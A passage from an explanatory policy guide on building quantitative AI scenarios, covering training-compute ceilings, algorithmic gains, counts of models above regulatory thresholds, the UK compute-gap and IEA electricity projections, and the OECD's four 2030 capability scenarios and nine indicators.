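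Data limits compute less directly. Developers usually get the best results by increasing model size and training data in equal proportion, and the compute required is proportional to their product. A training run with 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4 would therefore need a model about 100 times as large and about 100 times as much data. The Government Office for Science warns that developers may run out of public text written by people before 2030. They can also use video, audio and material written by other models, and Hobbs and colleagues think data will probably keep growing through 2030. Nobody knows how well these substitutes will work at that scale.

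The financial limit is the hardest to calculate because it depends on what AI earns. Epoch AI finds that the cost of training leading models rises 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a run that costs $500 million today would cost about $260 billion in five years. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that investment by the five largest cloud companies was on course to exceed their operating cash flow by the third quarter of that year. In August, it concluded from a case study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. If both findings are right, companies can still pay for growth, but they increasingly need lenders or investors who expect it to continue. The Government Office for Science also cites a warning from Edelman and Ho that larger projects take longer, which delays returns and could put investors off.

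For a scenario, a unit would calculate the trend and all four ceilings for each year and use the lowest number. It should also record which limit applied, because governments can, for example, approve power lines faster but have much less control over whether AI products make money.

### Adding better algorithms

Effective compute requires one more multiplication. If algorithms improve by a constant factor each year, then

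effective compute = training compute × (yearly algorithmic gain)ⁿ

Epoch AI's central estimate is that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. Hobbs and colleagues report that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, a gain of 2.8 times a year. If training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold a year and is about 36 million times as high after seven years.

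That number is less exact than it looks. Epoch AI's range for gains from algorithms runs from twofold to sixfold a year, which would put the increase anywhere from 2 million to 4.6 billion times. The choice of algorithmic rate therefore changes the result about 2,200-fold, while the choice between twofold and fourfold annual growth in training compute changes it 128-fold. A unit that spends months studying power grids but copies in a single figure for algorithms is concentrating on the smaller uncertainty.

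The two rates may also be connected. Researchers need compute to test new algorithms, so a shortage of chips could slow both. Hobbs and colleagues list this as an open question. If the connection is strong, a low scenario should combine slow growth in compute with slow gains from algorithms. If each doubled every year, effective compute would grow about 16,000 times over seven years. Using the usual threefold annual gain from algorithms instead would give about 280,000 times, which would be too high for a low scenario.

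Progress in algorithms may be uneven. One invention, the transformer (the design behind today's language models), accounted for more than a tenth of the efficiency gains between 2012 and 2023. A constant yearly rate that is a fair average over a decade can therefore be badly wrong for a particular four-year period.

### Why training for reasoning must slow down

Some growth rates cannot last because they describe part of a total that is growing more slowly. Hobbs and colleagues report that the compute developers use to train models to reason has been growing tenfold a year, while total training compute grows fourfold. At those rates, the share that goes to reasoning rises 2.5-fold a year, which cannot continue once it reaches 100%.

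Reasoning would take up all training compute in about five years if its share starts at 1%, or in two and a half if it starts at 10%. Hobbs and colleagues nevertheless expect reasoning to reach this limit as early as 2026. The note to their chart helps explain the earlier date. OpenAI said it had used ten times as much compute to train its reasoning model o3 as it had for o1, and it announced the two models only about four months apart. At that pace, reasoning training would grow from 1% to 100% of the total in about ten months. The limit follows from arithmetic, but a single comparison between two models from one company is weak evidence for an exact date.

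Once the compute used for reasoning training nears total training compute, it can grow only as fast as the total. Extending the tenfold growth rate to 2030 would give reasoning training more compute than all training combined, which is impossible. Scenario writers should also be careful about extrapolating the rapid progress that followed the first reasoning models, because part of it may have come from a one-time shift of compute into a method that had received very little.

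### How many models a regulator will have to oversee

Regulators can use the same projections to estimate how many models will cross a legal threshold. Kumar, of the University of Edinburgh, and Manning, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, published the most detailed public estimate in April 2025. They started with all the compute available for AI and divided it up.

Kumar and Manning used two estimates of how fast that compute was growing: 6.3-fold a year, based on past training runs, and 3.4-fold, from a 2024 forecast by Dean. They gave Dean's figure three times as much weight, a choice they admit is subjective, and arrived at 4.1-fold. They then assumed that developers would use 40% of the compute to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They also assumed that models within a factor of ten of the largest one would keep taking about 90% of training compute,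 as they had in recent years. They let the largest run's share of each year's total vary between 5% and 50%, ran the calculation 1,000 times with different values, and counted the models above each threshold.

| Training compute | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
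| Above 10²⁷ FLOP | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |

The table gives the median result, with the 90% range in brackets. The top row uses the AI Act's threshold. Epoch AI separately forecast about 30 models above the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The two forecasts agree reasonably well for the near term.

Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within their predicted ranges. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they built the method on data from 2017 to 2023, which include the test years. Their ranges also leave out some important uncertainty. They assumed that training released models takes 30% to 40% of AI compute, but they mention an Epoch AI model in which training takes 90% in 2024 and 70% in 2028. Their data cover only notable models, so their central estimates are probably too low.

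Juijn warned in 2024 that ten specialists at the EU AI Office might have more than 100 models to oversee in 2026. Epoch AI had counted about 30 models above the AI Act's threshold by April 2025, six of them from the previous two months. If that pace held, there would be about 90 by the end of 2026. Kumar and Manning's middle forecast is 77, and 100 is well within their range. Juijn's figure may have been somewhat high, but eight or nine models per specialist would be nearly as hard to manage as ten.

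None of these figures is the number of models that the Office must legally supervise. The AI Act doesn't apply to models that companies offer only outside the EU, and it is unclear whether image and video generators count as general-purpose AI. But a company that modifies somebody else's model may take on legal duties, which would add to the Office's work. Some models are too close to the threshold to classify with confidence. For example, Epoch AI lists Aramco's Metabrain AI at 1.1×10²⁵ FLOP, only 10% above the threshold, and marks the estimate as low-precision.

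The forecasts are still useful for planning, because they show how the design of a rule affects the number of staff needed to enforce it. With a fixed threshold, the number of new models covered rises every year. Kumar and Manning also tried a threshold that moves with the largest model, covering only models within a factor of ten of the largest so far. This would cover about 15 new models a year through 2028, with a 90% range of roughly 6 to 35, which a regulator could staff for. But a model could stop being covered because a competitor had built a bigger one, even though it was as dangerous as before. Which threshold is better depends on whether the danger comes from what a model can do in absolute terms or from its being ahead of everyone else's defences.

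### Compute in the UK and OECD scenarios

The UK's *AI Scenarios 2030* gives no compute figure for any of its five futures, although compute affects several of them. In "Slow Burn", a shortage of compute helps slow progress after 2028. In "Open Frontier", a geopolitical conflict disrupts the supply of chips. In "Augmented Growth", limited compute is one reason people stay involved in most tasks. The scenarios with high adoption assume that the world's stock of AI computing power keeps growing exponentially and that training keeps getting more efficient. The Government Office for Science calls these assumptions "highly uncertain" and recommends further modelling to test whether technical limits would rule out the futures it describes.

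The evidence annex contains one projection, which is inconsistent with the trend it cites. In June 2026, the office wrote that the performance of leading clusters of AI chips had doubled every ten months since 2020, and that "in line with this trend" clusters could be up to 20 times as powerful by 2028. Doubling every ten months from June 2026 would make clusters about 3.6 times as powerful by the start of 2028 and 8 times by the end of that year. They would not be 20 times as powerful until January 2030.

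An old starting date may explain the difference. The figure of twenty times by the end of 2028 is correct if "today" means about May 2025. The office cites Epoch AI's database of chip clusters. *GPU Clusters*, a September 2025 version of that database by Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, describes the largest clusters as of May 2025 and estimates that the database covers only 10–20% of the world's cluster performance. Epoch AI has since retired the database and refers readers to its data-centre records.

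Those newer records make the claim look less far-fetched. The largest data centre's computing capacity has been doubling every seven months, and if that continued, it would grow about 20-fold between June 2026 and the end of 2028. Epoch AI considers faster growth unlikely through 2028. "Up to 20 times" is therefore defensible as an upper limit, but the office should have given about 8 times as its own result.

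The OECD paper has more on compute, including Sevilla and colleagues' ceiling, the electricity it would require and the limits on training for reasoning. But Hobbs and colleagues define their four scenarios by whether AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. In their annex on extrapolating trends, they project the length of the tasks that AI can complete rather than the amount of compute. They cite the ceiling as evidence that developers could keep scaling until 2030, but they don't derive a scenario from it.

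Even rough numbers would help readers of both sets of scenarios. Suppose that in "Slow Burn" training compute grows fivefold a year from Grok 4 until mid-2028 and then stops growing. The largest run would still take about 6×10²⁸ FLOP, 125 times as much as Grok 4. In the OECD's "Progress Stalls", the turning point comes after 2025 and is due to the limits of current methods, so developers might go on building larger models and gain little from them. An energy ministry would need a different plan for each scenario, though an official could easily treat them as the same cautious one.

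## How scenarios of future inference capacity are calculated

Inference capacity has to serve everybody who uses AI, so analysts must also estimate how many people and companies will use it, how often and for what, whereas the size of the largest training run depends on what a few developers decide to build. The UK government's main attempt is DSIT's *Compute Evidence Annex* (2025), which provides the numbers behind the department's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), a plan for the country's computing infrastructure. The underlying model, which DSIT commissioned from the consultancy McKinsey, projects demand and supply from 2024 to 2035 in gigawatts of IT load.

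### From users to gigawatts

McKinsey estimated demand for each kind of computing separately and added up the results. For businesses, it looked at which tasks AI could automate in each industry. It then estimated what firms would spend on generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, from the industry's adoption rate and the amount of computing that typical uses require. The last step turns money into electrical power:

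capacity in watts = spending ÷ operating cost per watt

DSIT doesn't give the cost that McKinsey used here, but elsewhere it puts the operating cost of a London data centre at £9.5 per watt. At that price, £19 billion would pay for 2 gigawatts. If the true cost were 20% lower, it would pay for 2.5 gigawatts.

McKinsey estimated consumer demand by multiplying how many times a day a person with internet access would use a language model by the compute needed for each use. It projected training demand from the known costs of OpenAI and similar companies, again converting money into watts, and it treated the public sector much like business. For the remaining AI work, it used forecasts of Nvidia's chip shipments, and for traditional computing, such as websites and databases, it used shipments of ordinary processors. Most of these calculations stop at 2030. McKinsey extended them to 2035 in line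 with global trends, so the later figures are less certain.

| Gigawatts of IT load in 2035 | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | 7.4 | 9.6 | 13.6 |
| of which AI | 5.0 | 7.2 | 11.2 |
| Supply | 5.4 | 8.5 | 11.0 |
| of which AI | 3.6 | 6.0 | 8.2 |

Power demand in 2024 was 1.8 gigawatts, about a third of it for AI. Traditional computing needs 2.4 gigawatts in all three demand scenarios for 2035, so the scenarios differ only in their assumptions about AI. In the terms used earlier, they are projections with different inputs, not full scenarios.

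Most of the growth comes from inference. According to DSIT, inference's share of UK demand rises from 16% in 2023 to between 57% and 71% in 2035. If the lowest share is applied to the lowest demand estimate and the highest share to the highest estimate, inference alone would need 4.2 to 9.7 gigawatts. The UK's data centres had a total capacity of 1.8 gigawatts in 2024.

The cost per watt looks unreliable. DSIT estimates that training GPT-4 in the UK would have cost about £9.5 billion, assuming it needed a 1-gigawatt data centre. Earlier in the same document, however, DSIT puts the power needed at between 10 and 100 megawatts, a hundredth to a tenth of that. Outsiders can't tell whether McKinsey's conversion of training costs has the same problem, because the workings are not public.

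The other factor is the compute needed for each interaction. DSIT cites a McKinsey estimate that compute per token (a word or part of a word) could rise by up to 1.3 times a year as models become more complex. It also reports that the energy used per ChatGPT prompt has fallen tenfold since 2023. Both can be true because chips have also improved. The balance between these trends compounds every year and could easily matter more than how quickly banks or retailers adopt AI. McKinsey's sources for these figures include *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner that predicted very fast progress.

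To estimate supply, McKinsey started with data centres that companies were already expanding or had announced, then used the UK's share of investment by the five largest cloud companies to estimate how many more would be built. That share has been around 9%, and DSIT expects it to fall to 5% by 2030, possibly because of expensive power, slow approvals, high building costs and a shortage of land. In the low scenario, planning and grid delays persist. In the medium scenario, the government fixes the grid delays, but electricity stays expensive and planning complicated. The high scenario requires major policy and infrastructure reforms.

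### A compute gap of five, three or one gigawatts

The compute gap is projected demand minus projected supply. In its executive summary, DSIT warns that without intervention the UK could face a gap of 5 gigawatts by 2030. It projects supply of 3.3 gigawatts that year and demand of 5.1 to 8.5. Only demand near the top of that range would produce a 5-gigawatt gap, since 8.5 minus 3.3 is 5.2. DSIT writes "up to" 5 gigawatts in the main text but omits "up to" from the summary.

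McKinsey expected a smaller gap of 3 gigawatts. According to the method note at the end of the annex, there are nine combinations of supply and demand, and McKinsey considered the most likely to be medium demand of 6.3 gigawatts with "base" supply of 3.3 gigawatts.

The annual charts show a third figure for the gap between supply and demand. In the medium supply scenario, the UK has 5.3 gigawatts in 2030, with 3.2 for AI and 2.1 for everything else. Medium demand that year is only 1 gigawatt higher, and the gap never exceeds 1.6 gigawatts up to 2035.

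| Gap in 2030 (gigawatts) | Low demand (5.1) | Medium demand (6.3) | High demand (8.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply of 3.3 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 5.2 |
| Supply of 5.3 | none (0.2 spare) | 1.0 | 3.2 |

The "base" supply of 3.3 gigawatts is probably the low scenario with a different label. If it grew by about 10% a year from 2030, as the medium scenario does, it would reach 5.4 gigawatts in 2035, which is the low scenario's figure for that year. To reach the medium scenario's 8.5 gigawatts, it would have to grow by 21% a year.

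If so, the UK would be about 3 gigawatts short under medium demand if planning and grid delays continued, and about 1 gigawatt short if the government fixed the grid delays. A minister could use that comparison to estimate roughly how much that reform would reduce the shortfall. The headline gap of 5 gigawatts is much less useful because it combines the highest demand with the lowest supply, and strong demand would normally attract investors to build more. Planning rules could still hold them back, so the combination is possible and a government might reasonably use it as a stress test, but DSIT should have labelled it as one.

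By 2035, the nine combinations of supply and demand scenarios range from a shortage of 8.2 gigawatts to a surplus of 3.6 gigawatts, and three of them produce a surplus. DSIT warns that supply could fall short "even under optimistic conditions", but the high supply scenario leads to a shortage in 2035 only if demand is also high.

### What the gap leaves out

The demand figures exclude any major growth in UK training of the most advanced ("frontier") models, which DSIT notes would add to the demand shown. Leaving it out is reasonable because developers can train models almost anywhere, and power cost about four times as much in the UK as in the US in 2023. However, a single gigawatt-scale training site would double the medium gap.

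The demand figures include work that could run abroad. A British user's chatbot can answer from a data centre in Norway, whereas some health and defence data must stay in the UK. DSIT concludes that current supply meets this "sovereign" demand, even though the charts for its medium scenario show total demand 0.6 gigawatts above supply in 2025. The gap therefore doesn't mean that hospitals lack computing power. Some of the work moves to other countries, and some is never done because computing is too expensive or scarce. McKinsey's published method has no step in which a shortage raises prices and reduces demand.

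DSIT lists ways in which the gap could shrink. Models could need less compute, as the Chinese company DeepSeek showed in 2025, although cheaper and better models might also attract more users. Generative AI might not be widely adopted, or investors could build more than McKinsey expected. The government's goal for AI Growth Zones, areas where it makes data centres easier to build, is at least 6 gigawatts of AI-ready capacity by 2030, almost double the 3.2 gigawatts for AI in the medium supply scenario.

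DSIT calls the work preliminary and says it isn't an agreed government forecast, but others have treated it as firmer than that. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty, Security, Scale* repeats the warning of a serious gap, argues that Growth Zones alone can't close it, and calls for the national energy system operator to build DSIT's demand estimate into its plans. To do that, a grid planner would need to know which of the three demand scenarios to use and how much of the demand will be in Britain.

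### How a projection became a target

McKinsey projected that the public sector would need up to 0.2 gigawatts by 2030, mainly to run AI in healthcare. DSIT converts this into 420 exaFLOPs (420 billion billion operations a second), which it puts at 20 times the combined capacity of the country's flagship public supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. DSIT writes that this surge "underpins" its target of a 20-fold expansion of the AI Research Resource, a programme that gives researchers and small companies access to public supercomputers.

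The comparison is a weak basis for the target. The projection mostly covers hospitals and other public services that run finished models, while the programme mainly serves researchers and people developing new products. The twentyfold ratio also compares what the whole public sector may need with what two research machines can do today. DSIT acknowledges that even the larger programme couldn't meet everyone's needs and would have to prioritise some users. The government announced the twentyfold goal in January 2025, six months before it published the annex, so the projection may have justified a number that ministers had already chosen.

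A target near the top of a range can be sensible if a shortage would do more harm than spare capacity. But the high-demand scenario, in which public-sector AI demand rises 22-fold between 2024 and 2030, is only one of three. A government that builds for it should explain why it would rather risk spare capacity than a shortage, and keep checking whether demand is growing as fast as in the scenario.

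### What happened to the annex after publication

The worst error outsiders have found is in the emissions estimate. In the original version, DSIT (2025) estimated that AI computing in the UK would cause between 0.025 and 0.142 million tonnes of CO₂ by 2035. Gabbatiss (2026) calculated in *CO2 from UK data centres could be ‘hundreds of times’ higher*, an analysis for the climate website Carbon Brief, that the higher figure implied less than 2 grams of CO₂ per kilowatt-hour. The government's goal for the electricity grid in 2030 is 50 grams. Even if only 5% of the data centres' electricity came from gas, he found, their emissions would be around 2 million tonnes a year.

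DSIT deleted its emissions estimate after Carbon Brief contacted the department. The corrections to DSIT's *Compute Evidence Annex* (2026) give a new estimate of 34 to 123 million tonnes over the ten years to 2035. That averages 3.4 to 12.3 million tonnes a year, about a hundred times the original figures. DSIT corrected only the environmental analysis and left the demand, supply and gap figures unchanged, although the emissions model uses McKinsey's demand projections as an input.

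The corrected version probably contains another mistake. DSIT now puts the UK's yearly water use for AI in 2035 at 0.1 to 0.5 trillion cubic metres. The original annex cited an estimate of 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres for AI worldwide in 2027. The UK alone would therefore use at least 15 times that global estimate, which suggests that somebody mixed up the units.

New evidence on supply may matter more for the compute gap. Gabbatiss reports, using figures from the energy regulator Ofgem, that the 71 planned data centres whose developers have made a financial commitment would together need about 20 gigawatts of electricity. All 140 or so proposals would need 50 gigawatts. Many will fail to get funding or planning permission, and grid power also has to cover cooling. But if a quarter of the 20 gigawatts were running by 2030 and three quarters of that power reached the computing equipment,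 UK supply would be about 5.5 gigawatts. That is slightly more than in McKinsey's medium scenario and far above the 3.3 gigawatts used to calculate the headline gap.

### Gigawatts, chips and terawatt-hours

Energy agencies usually count the electricity that data centres use in a year, in terawatt-hours, and not their capacity in gigawatts. One gigawatt of IT load shows how the units relate:

- Chips: DSIT counts 1 gigawatt as about a million high-end chips, assuming that each draws 1,000 watts and that nothing else uses power. If memory, networking and other equipment add 40%, the same gigawatt supports about 700,000 chips.
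- Electricity: a year has 8,760 hours, so 1 gigawatt at full load uses 8.8 terawatt-hours. At 90% load, which Gabbatiss assumes, it uses 7.9. If cooling and other overheads take a fifth of the building's electricity, the total is 9.9.

The average load of data centres is easy to overestimate. Gabbatiss reports that the UK's 1.8 gigawatts of data centres consume more than 2% of national electricity, and that the country uses 37 gigawatts on average. If the share is only slightly above 2%, the data centres average about 0.8 gigawatts, less than half their capacity. A calculation that assumes they run at 90% of capacity would then give about twice their actual load.

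### The International Energy Agency's cases

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy policy, starts from industry projections of how many servers manufacturers will ship, then calculates how much electricity those servers and their buildings will need. This avoids some of the difficulties of predicting how people will use AI. The method works well for the next few years because companies order equipment in advance, but it is less informative about 2035, so the agency adds three alternatives to its central projection. The table gives the results from the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, part of a report published in April 2025.

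| Case | What changes | Data centres' electricity use in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Base Case | Central assumptions | about 1,200 TWh |
| Lift-Off | Faster adoption and fewer supply problems | more than 1,700 TWh |
| High Efficiency | Better hardware and software, same demand for AI | about 970 TWh |
| Headwinds | Slower adoption, local bottlenecks and tight supply chains | about 700 TWh |

The IEA's highest figure for 2035 is about 2.4 times its lowest, a wider range than DSIT's, whose high demand is 1.8 times its low demand. The IEA also names each case after its cause. Electricity use is below the Base Case in both High Efficiency and Headwinds, but AI use matches the Base Case in High Efficiency and is lower in Headwinds. An energy ministry might plan the same power lines for both, but a labour ministry would expect very different effects on jobs. DSIT's "low" scenario combines slower adoption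 and technical progress in one number, so readers can't separate the two.

The IEA's Base Case projects that data centres will use 945 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from 415 in 2024. The agency raised this projection by only 6% over the next 19 months. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (IEA, April 2026) updated it to 950, and *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026) reports about 1,000 from the agency's annual outlook that November. Data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025, as the agency had expected, but one year is a short test, and the alternative scenarios differ much more after 2030. In April 2026 the IEA considered very fast growth before 2030 less likely because of shortages of equipment and chips, but thought that demand after 2030 could be higher than its central projection.

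DSIT wrongly attributes all 945 terawatt-hours to "AI-optimised" data centres, and the error remained after the corrections of April 2026. The IEA gives the figure for all data centres, including those that host websites and company records. In the IEA's projections, servers with AI chips account for almost half of the increase between 2024 and 2030, and their electricity use grows by 30% a year. This suggests that they would use roughly 300 terawatt-hours in 2030, excluding cooling, or about a third of the total.

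### A forecast with ten times as much AI capacity

In its *Compute Forecast*, Europe 2031, an independent project that wrote a scenario about Europe's place in AI, projects that global AI capacity will rise from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 by 2031. The project adapted an earlier forecast by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, which projected 435 gigawatts by 2030. Europe 2031 assumes that growth will slow from a factor of 2.2 a year now to 1.25 by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

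The project checked its result against those machines. It expects there to be about 700 of them by 2031 and calculates that they could produce chips for 780 to 870 gigawatts of AI computing between 2026 and 2031. Growth from 30 to 370 gigawatts would take roughly two fifths of that output. This means the chips could physically be made, but the check doesn't cover whether there will be enough electricity to run them.

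The forecast in Europe 2031 is hard to reconcile with the IEA's. If capacity grows by a factor of 1.25 in the last year of the forecast, it must be about 300 gigawatts in 2030. Even at half load, that would use about 1,300 terawatt-hours a year, more than the IEA expects all data centres to use. The IEA expects the electricity use of AI-focused data centres to triple between 2025 and 2030, while Europe 2031 forecasts that AI capacity will grow about tenfold from the start of 2026.

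Recent data are inconclusive. The IEA found that electricity use by AI-focused data centres grew 50% in 2025, and it would need to grow only about 25% a year from now on to triple in five years. The agency's satellite tracking also shows that the capacity of the most advanced AI data centres more than tripled in 18 months, which is about a doubling each year and close to Europe 2031's current rate. But the agency also has evidence of shortages of memory chips, gas turbines and grid connections, most of which a check based only on chip-printing machines would miss. The IEA's figure looks like the better central projection for 2030, but a foresight unit would be unwise to treat even the agency's Lift-Off case as the maximum.

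For Europe, the project instead added up existing and announced AI data centres, which gave 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026 and almost 21 by 2031, about 5% of the world total. Europe 2031 warns that some announced sites may never open and that other sites may still be secret. France has 37% of Europe's capacity in 2031, followed by Norway and Germany with 9% each. The UK isn't among the top three, so it can have at most about 1.9 gigawatts, around half of what McKinsey's medium supply scenario gives for AI in the same year. In a more ambitious alternative, Europe reaches 15% of the world total, or about 56 gigawatts.

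The unit of measurement also affects these shares. Europe 2031 estimates that China has 11.5% of the world's AI compute measured in gigawatts but only about 5% in H100 equivalents, because Chinese chips do less computing with the same power. The project uses gigawatts because they are more useful for planning power grids. A foresight unit that wanted to know how many AI systems each country could run would do better with H100 equivalents.

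### How many AI agents can a gigawatt run?

A labour ministry might want to know how many AI agents will be working in 2030. This number is the available power divided by the power each agent uses, but the power used per agent is changing too fast to predict.

If a simple text answer uses 0.3 watt-hours, one gigawatt could produce about 3.3 billion answers an hour. The IEA reports that demanding uses, including agents and video generation, can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as simple text. The same gigawatt could complete 11 million agent tasks an hour if each takes 300 times as much energy, or 1.1 million if each takes 3,000 times as much.

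Efficiency adds more uncertainty. According to the IEA, the energy used for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. DSIT reported a tenfold fall for ChatGPT prompts since 2023, which is closer to tenfold in two years. Over four years, the same power could do 10,000 times as much work at the faster rate and 100 times as much at the slower one. Combined with the two estimates of an agent's energy use, this makes estimates of inference capacity for a fixed number of gigawatts vary by a factor of 1,000.

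Developers may also use the efficiency gains to make agents work longer or check their answers more carefully, in which case the number of agents would rise much less than the gains alone would imply. An agent that spends most of its day waiting for a website or a colleague's reply uses very little compute, so many such agents can share one chip. A unit that publishes an estimate of the number of agents should therefore specify the task, model and year it assumes, and give the capacity in gigawatts so that others can redo the calculation.

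## How a scenario's AI capabilities are described

An official who knows how large the biggest training run of 2030 will be still doesn't know whether the resulting model could handle a planning application. Researchers do have formulas, called scaling laws, that relate the size of a training run to a model's performance. But "performance" here means the model's error when it predicts the next word of a text. In its simplest form, the law is

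error = k ÷ computeᵃ

Researchers estimate k and a by training models of different sizes. Early studies put a at about 0.05. With that value, a training run with 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, the OECD's ceiling for 2030, would cut the error by 37%. The formula does not show what share of planning applications the model would handle correctly.

Larger models have also done better on tests of science, maths and coding, which is why developers keep paying for scale. Hobbs and colleagues warn that this past pattern could break. A bigger model might keep getting better at predicting its training text without improving at anything people would pay for. Their discussion of two OpenAI models, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, shows how far measures of capability can diverge. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI marketed as its largest model, cost 15 times as much per word of output as GPT-4o. Yet it did not beat GPT-4o on LMArena,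 a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. LMArena users did not prefer GPT-5 either, although it answered 99.6% of competition maths questions correctly and GPT-4o only 42%. Some experts thought that many users never ask anything hard enough to notice the difference. Users also disliked GPT-5's cooler tone. A foresight unit could describe GPT-5 as a large advance or as hardly any advance, depending on which measure it chose.

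### How the OECD built its four scenarios

The OECD paper of February 2026 draws on published research, expert interviews, foresight methods such as horizon scanning, and extrapolation of past trends, using evidence up to October 2025. According to a meeting summary (OECD, 2025), the OECD's expert group on AI futures planned to study how AI might evolve before studying its effects on particular sectors. This probably explains why the scenarios describe what AI can do in 2030 but give little detail about jobs or security.

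Hobbs and colleagues interviewed nine specialists in computer science and robotics, among them the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They asked what the best systems of 2030 would do reliably, what those systems would still be unable to do, how much human help they would need, and what evidence pointed either way. The expert group then reviewed the draft. The result is four scenarios, each with a historical parallel:

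- **Progress Stalls:** The best systems of 2030 resemble those of 2025. They complete short, well-defined tasks but need detailed prompts and checking. The parallel is the airliner, whose speed rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots.
- **Progress Slows:** AI assistants handle well-defined work that would take a person hours or days, and people review the important decisions. Antibiotic research slowed in this way once scientists had made the easier discoveries.
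- **Progress Continues:** AI completes many month-long digital projects within limits that people set, but remains weaker in the physical world. The parallel is Moore's law, under which chips doubled in computing power roughly every two years for five decades.
- **Progress Accelerates:** AI matches or surpasses people at most or all cognitive work, though robots still lag behind. The cost of DNA sequencing fell at a similarly accelerating rate between 2000 and 2020.

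Which of these comes closest depends partly on what models are doing when they appear to reason, which experts dispute. Some think models mostly recombine what they have memorised, in which case current methods could soon reach a limit. Others point to studies that found models forming abstract concepts and using them to make predictions. Models still often fail on problems unlike those in their training data, so the question remains open.

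It also matters whether training for reasoning helps outside maths and coding, where a computer can check the answers. Another obstacle is that models, unlike people, don't keep learning after they are released. Developers work around this by letting models keep notes or consider more text at once, but nobody knows how much these methods can achieve.

Hobbs and colleagues give arguments for and against each scenario. They argue against a stall on the grounds that five years will probably bring some useful inventions, and that increasing scale would still bring some gains even if they were disappointing. Their arguments against acceleration are that researchers might still have to wait for the computing power to test research code even if AI could write it very quickly, and that new ideas may become harder to find.

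The four scenarios have no probabilities attached. When asked what they expected, the experts described levels of ability that fit Progress Slows and Progress Continues, but all of them found a wide range of outcomes plausible and had little confidence in their own predictions. Nine interviews would be weak evidence for a percentage. Such a forecast would also be difficult to score, because there is no agreed test for which scenario the AI of 2030 fits. Still, a busy reader who sees four scenarios without odds may treat them as equally likely. Knowing that the experts leaned towards the middle two would help that reader, but the executive summary leaves this out.

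### The nine capability indicators

Each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 on each of nine scales. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* explains that a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts helped develop the scales, and that 25 researchers reviewed them in late 2024. Level 1 covers problems that AI has already solved, such as finding information with Google Search. Level 5 covers every aspect of the corresponding human ability. AI receives the highest level at which it performs robustly and reliably. Experts use their judgement for abilities that lack good tests, including much of creativity and social interaction.

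| Indicator | Late 2024 and Progress Stalls | Progress Slows | Progress Continues | Progress Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
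| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Metacognition is the ability to check one's own reasoning and recognise what one doesn't know. Robotic intelligence means acting independently in a natural environment, which requires much more than moving objects. An OECD technical volume also contains a draft indicator for consciousness that the published set omits.

The scores make it easy to see where two scenarios differ. Progress Continues is one point ahead of Progress Slows on seven of the nine scales. But both score 3 for social interaction, even though their written descriptions are quite different. In Progress Slows, AI can manage simple exchanges with several people, while in Progress Continues it understands their motives and maintains relationships with them over time. A ministry that looked only at the table would conclude that AI would deal with the public equally well in both scenarios.

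Whole-number scores also don't show smaller gains. In Progress Slows, five scores are the same as in late 2024, but Hobbs and colleagues mark each as improved by less than a point. A single score can cover very uneven abilities. Models get a 3 for knowledge, learning and memory, although they can retrieve far more facts than any person and barely learn from experience. They also reason much worse in languages with little training data, so a government that works in Icelandic shouldn't rely on the general score for language.

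Some scales compare AI with an average person and others with an expert, so a score of 4 does not mean the same distance from human ability on every scale. The OECD lists this among the problems it wants to fix.

The starting scores were already old when the scenarios came out. Experts finalised them in November 2024, yet Progress Stalls gives the same scores to systems that resemble the best of 2025. By then, AI had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Either a year of progress was too small to raise any score by a point, or the baseline needed updating. The OECD had planned its first update for the start of 2026. In its *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities*, the indicators team asked outsiders for evidence to keep the ratings current that year.

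Scores are useful mainly because analysts can calculate with them. *The OECD AI Exposure Measure* compares the nine scores with what different occupations require and calculates a "capability gap" for each. A small gap means AI is close to having the abilities the job needs. According to Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks but could there be an upside?*, the gap is 2.0 for production jobs, 2.6 for sales, 5.8 for legal work and teaching, and 6.4 for community and social services. A labour ministry could replace today's scores with those of a scenario and recalculate the gaps for 2030, a use the OECD suggests. The results would keep the flaws of the scores, though. For example, moving from Progress Slows to Progress Continues would not change the social part of any job's gap.

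### When one ability lags behind

In the main scenarios, AI's abilities keep improving at roughly their current relative speeds. Hobbs and colleagues add eight variants, two for each scenario, to show what could happen if one ability fell behind or moved ahead.

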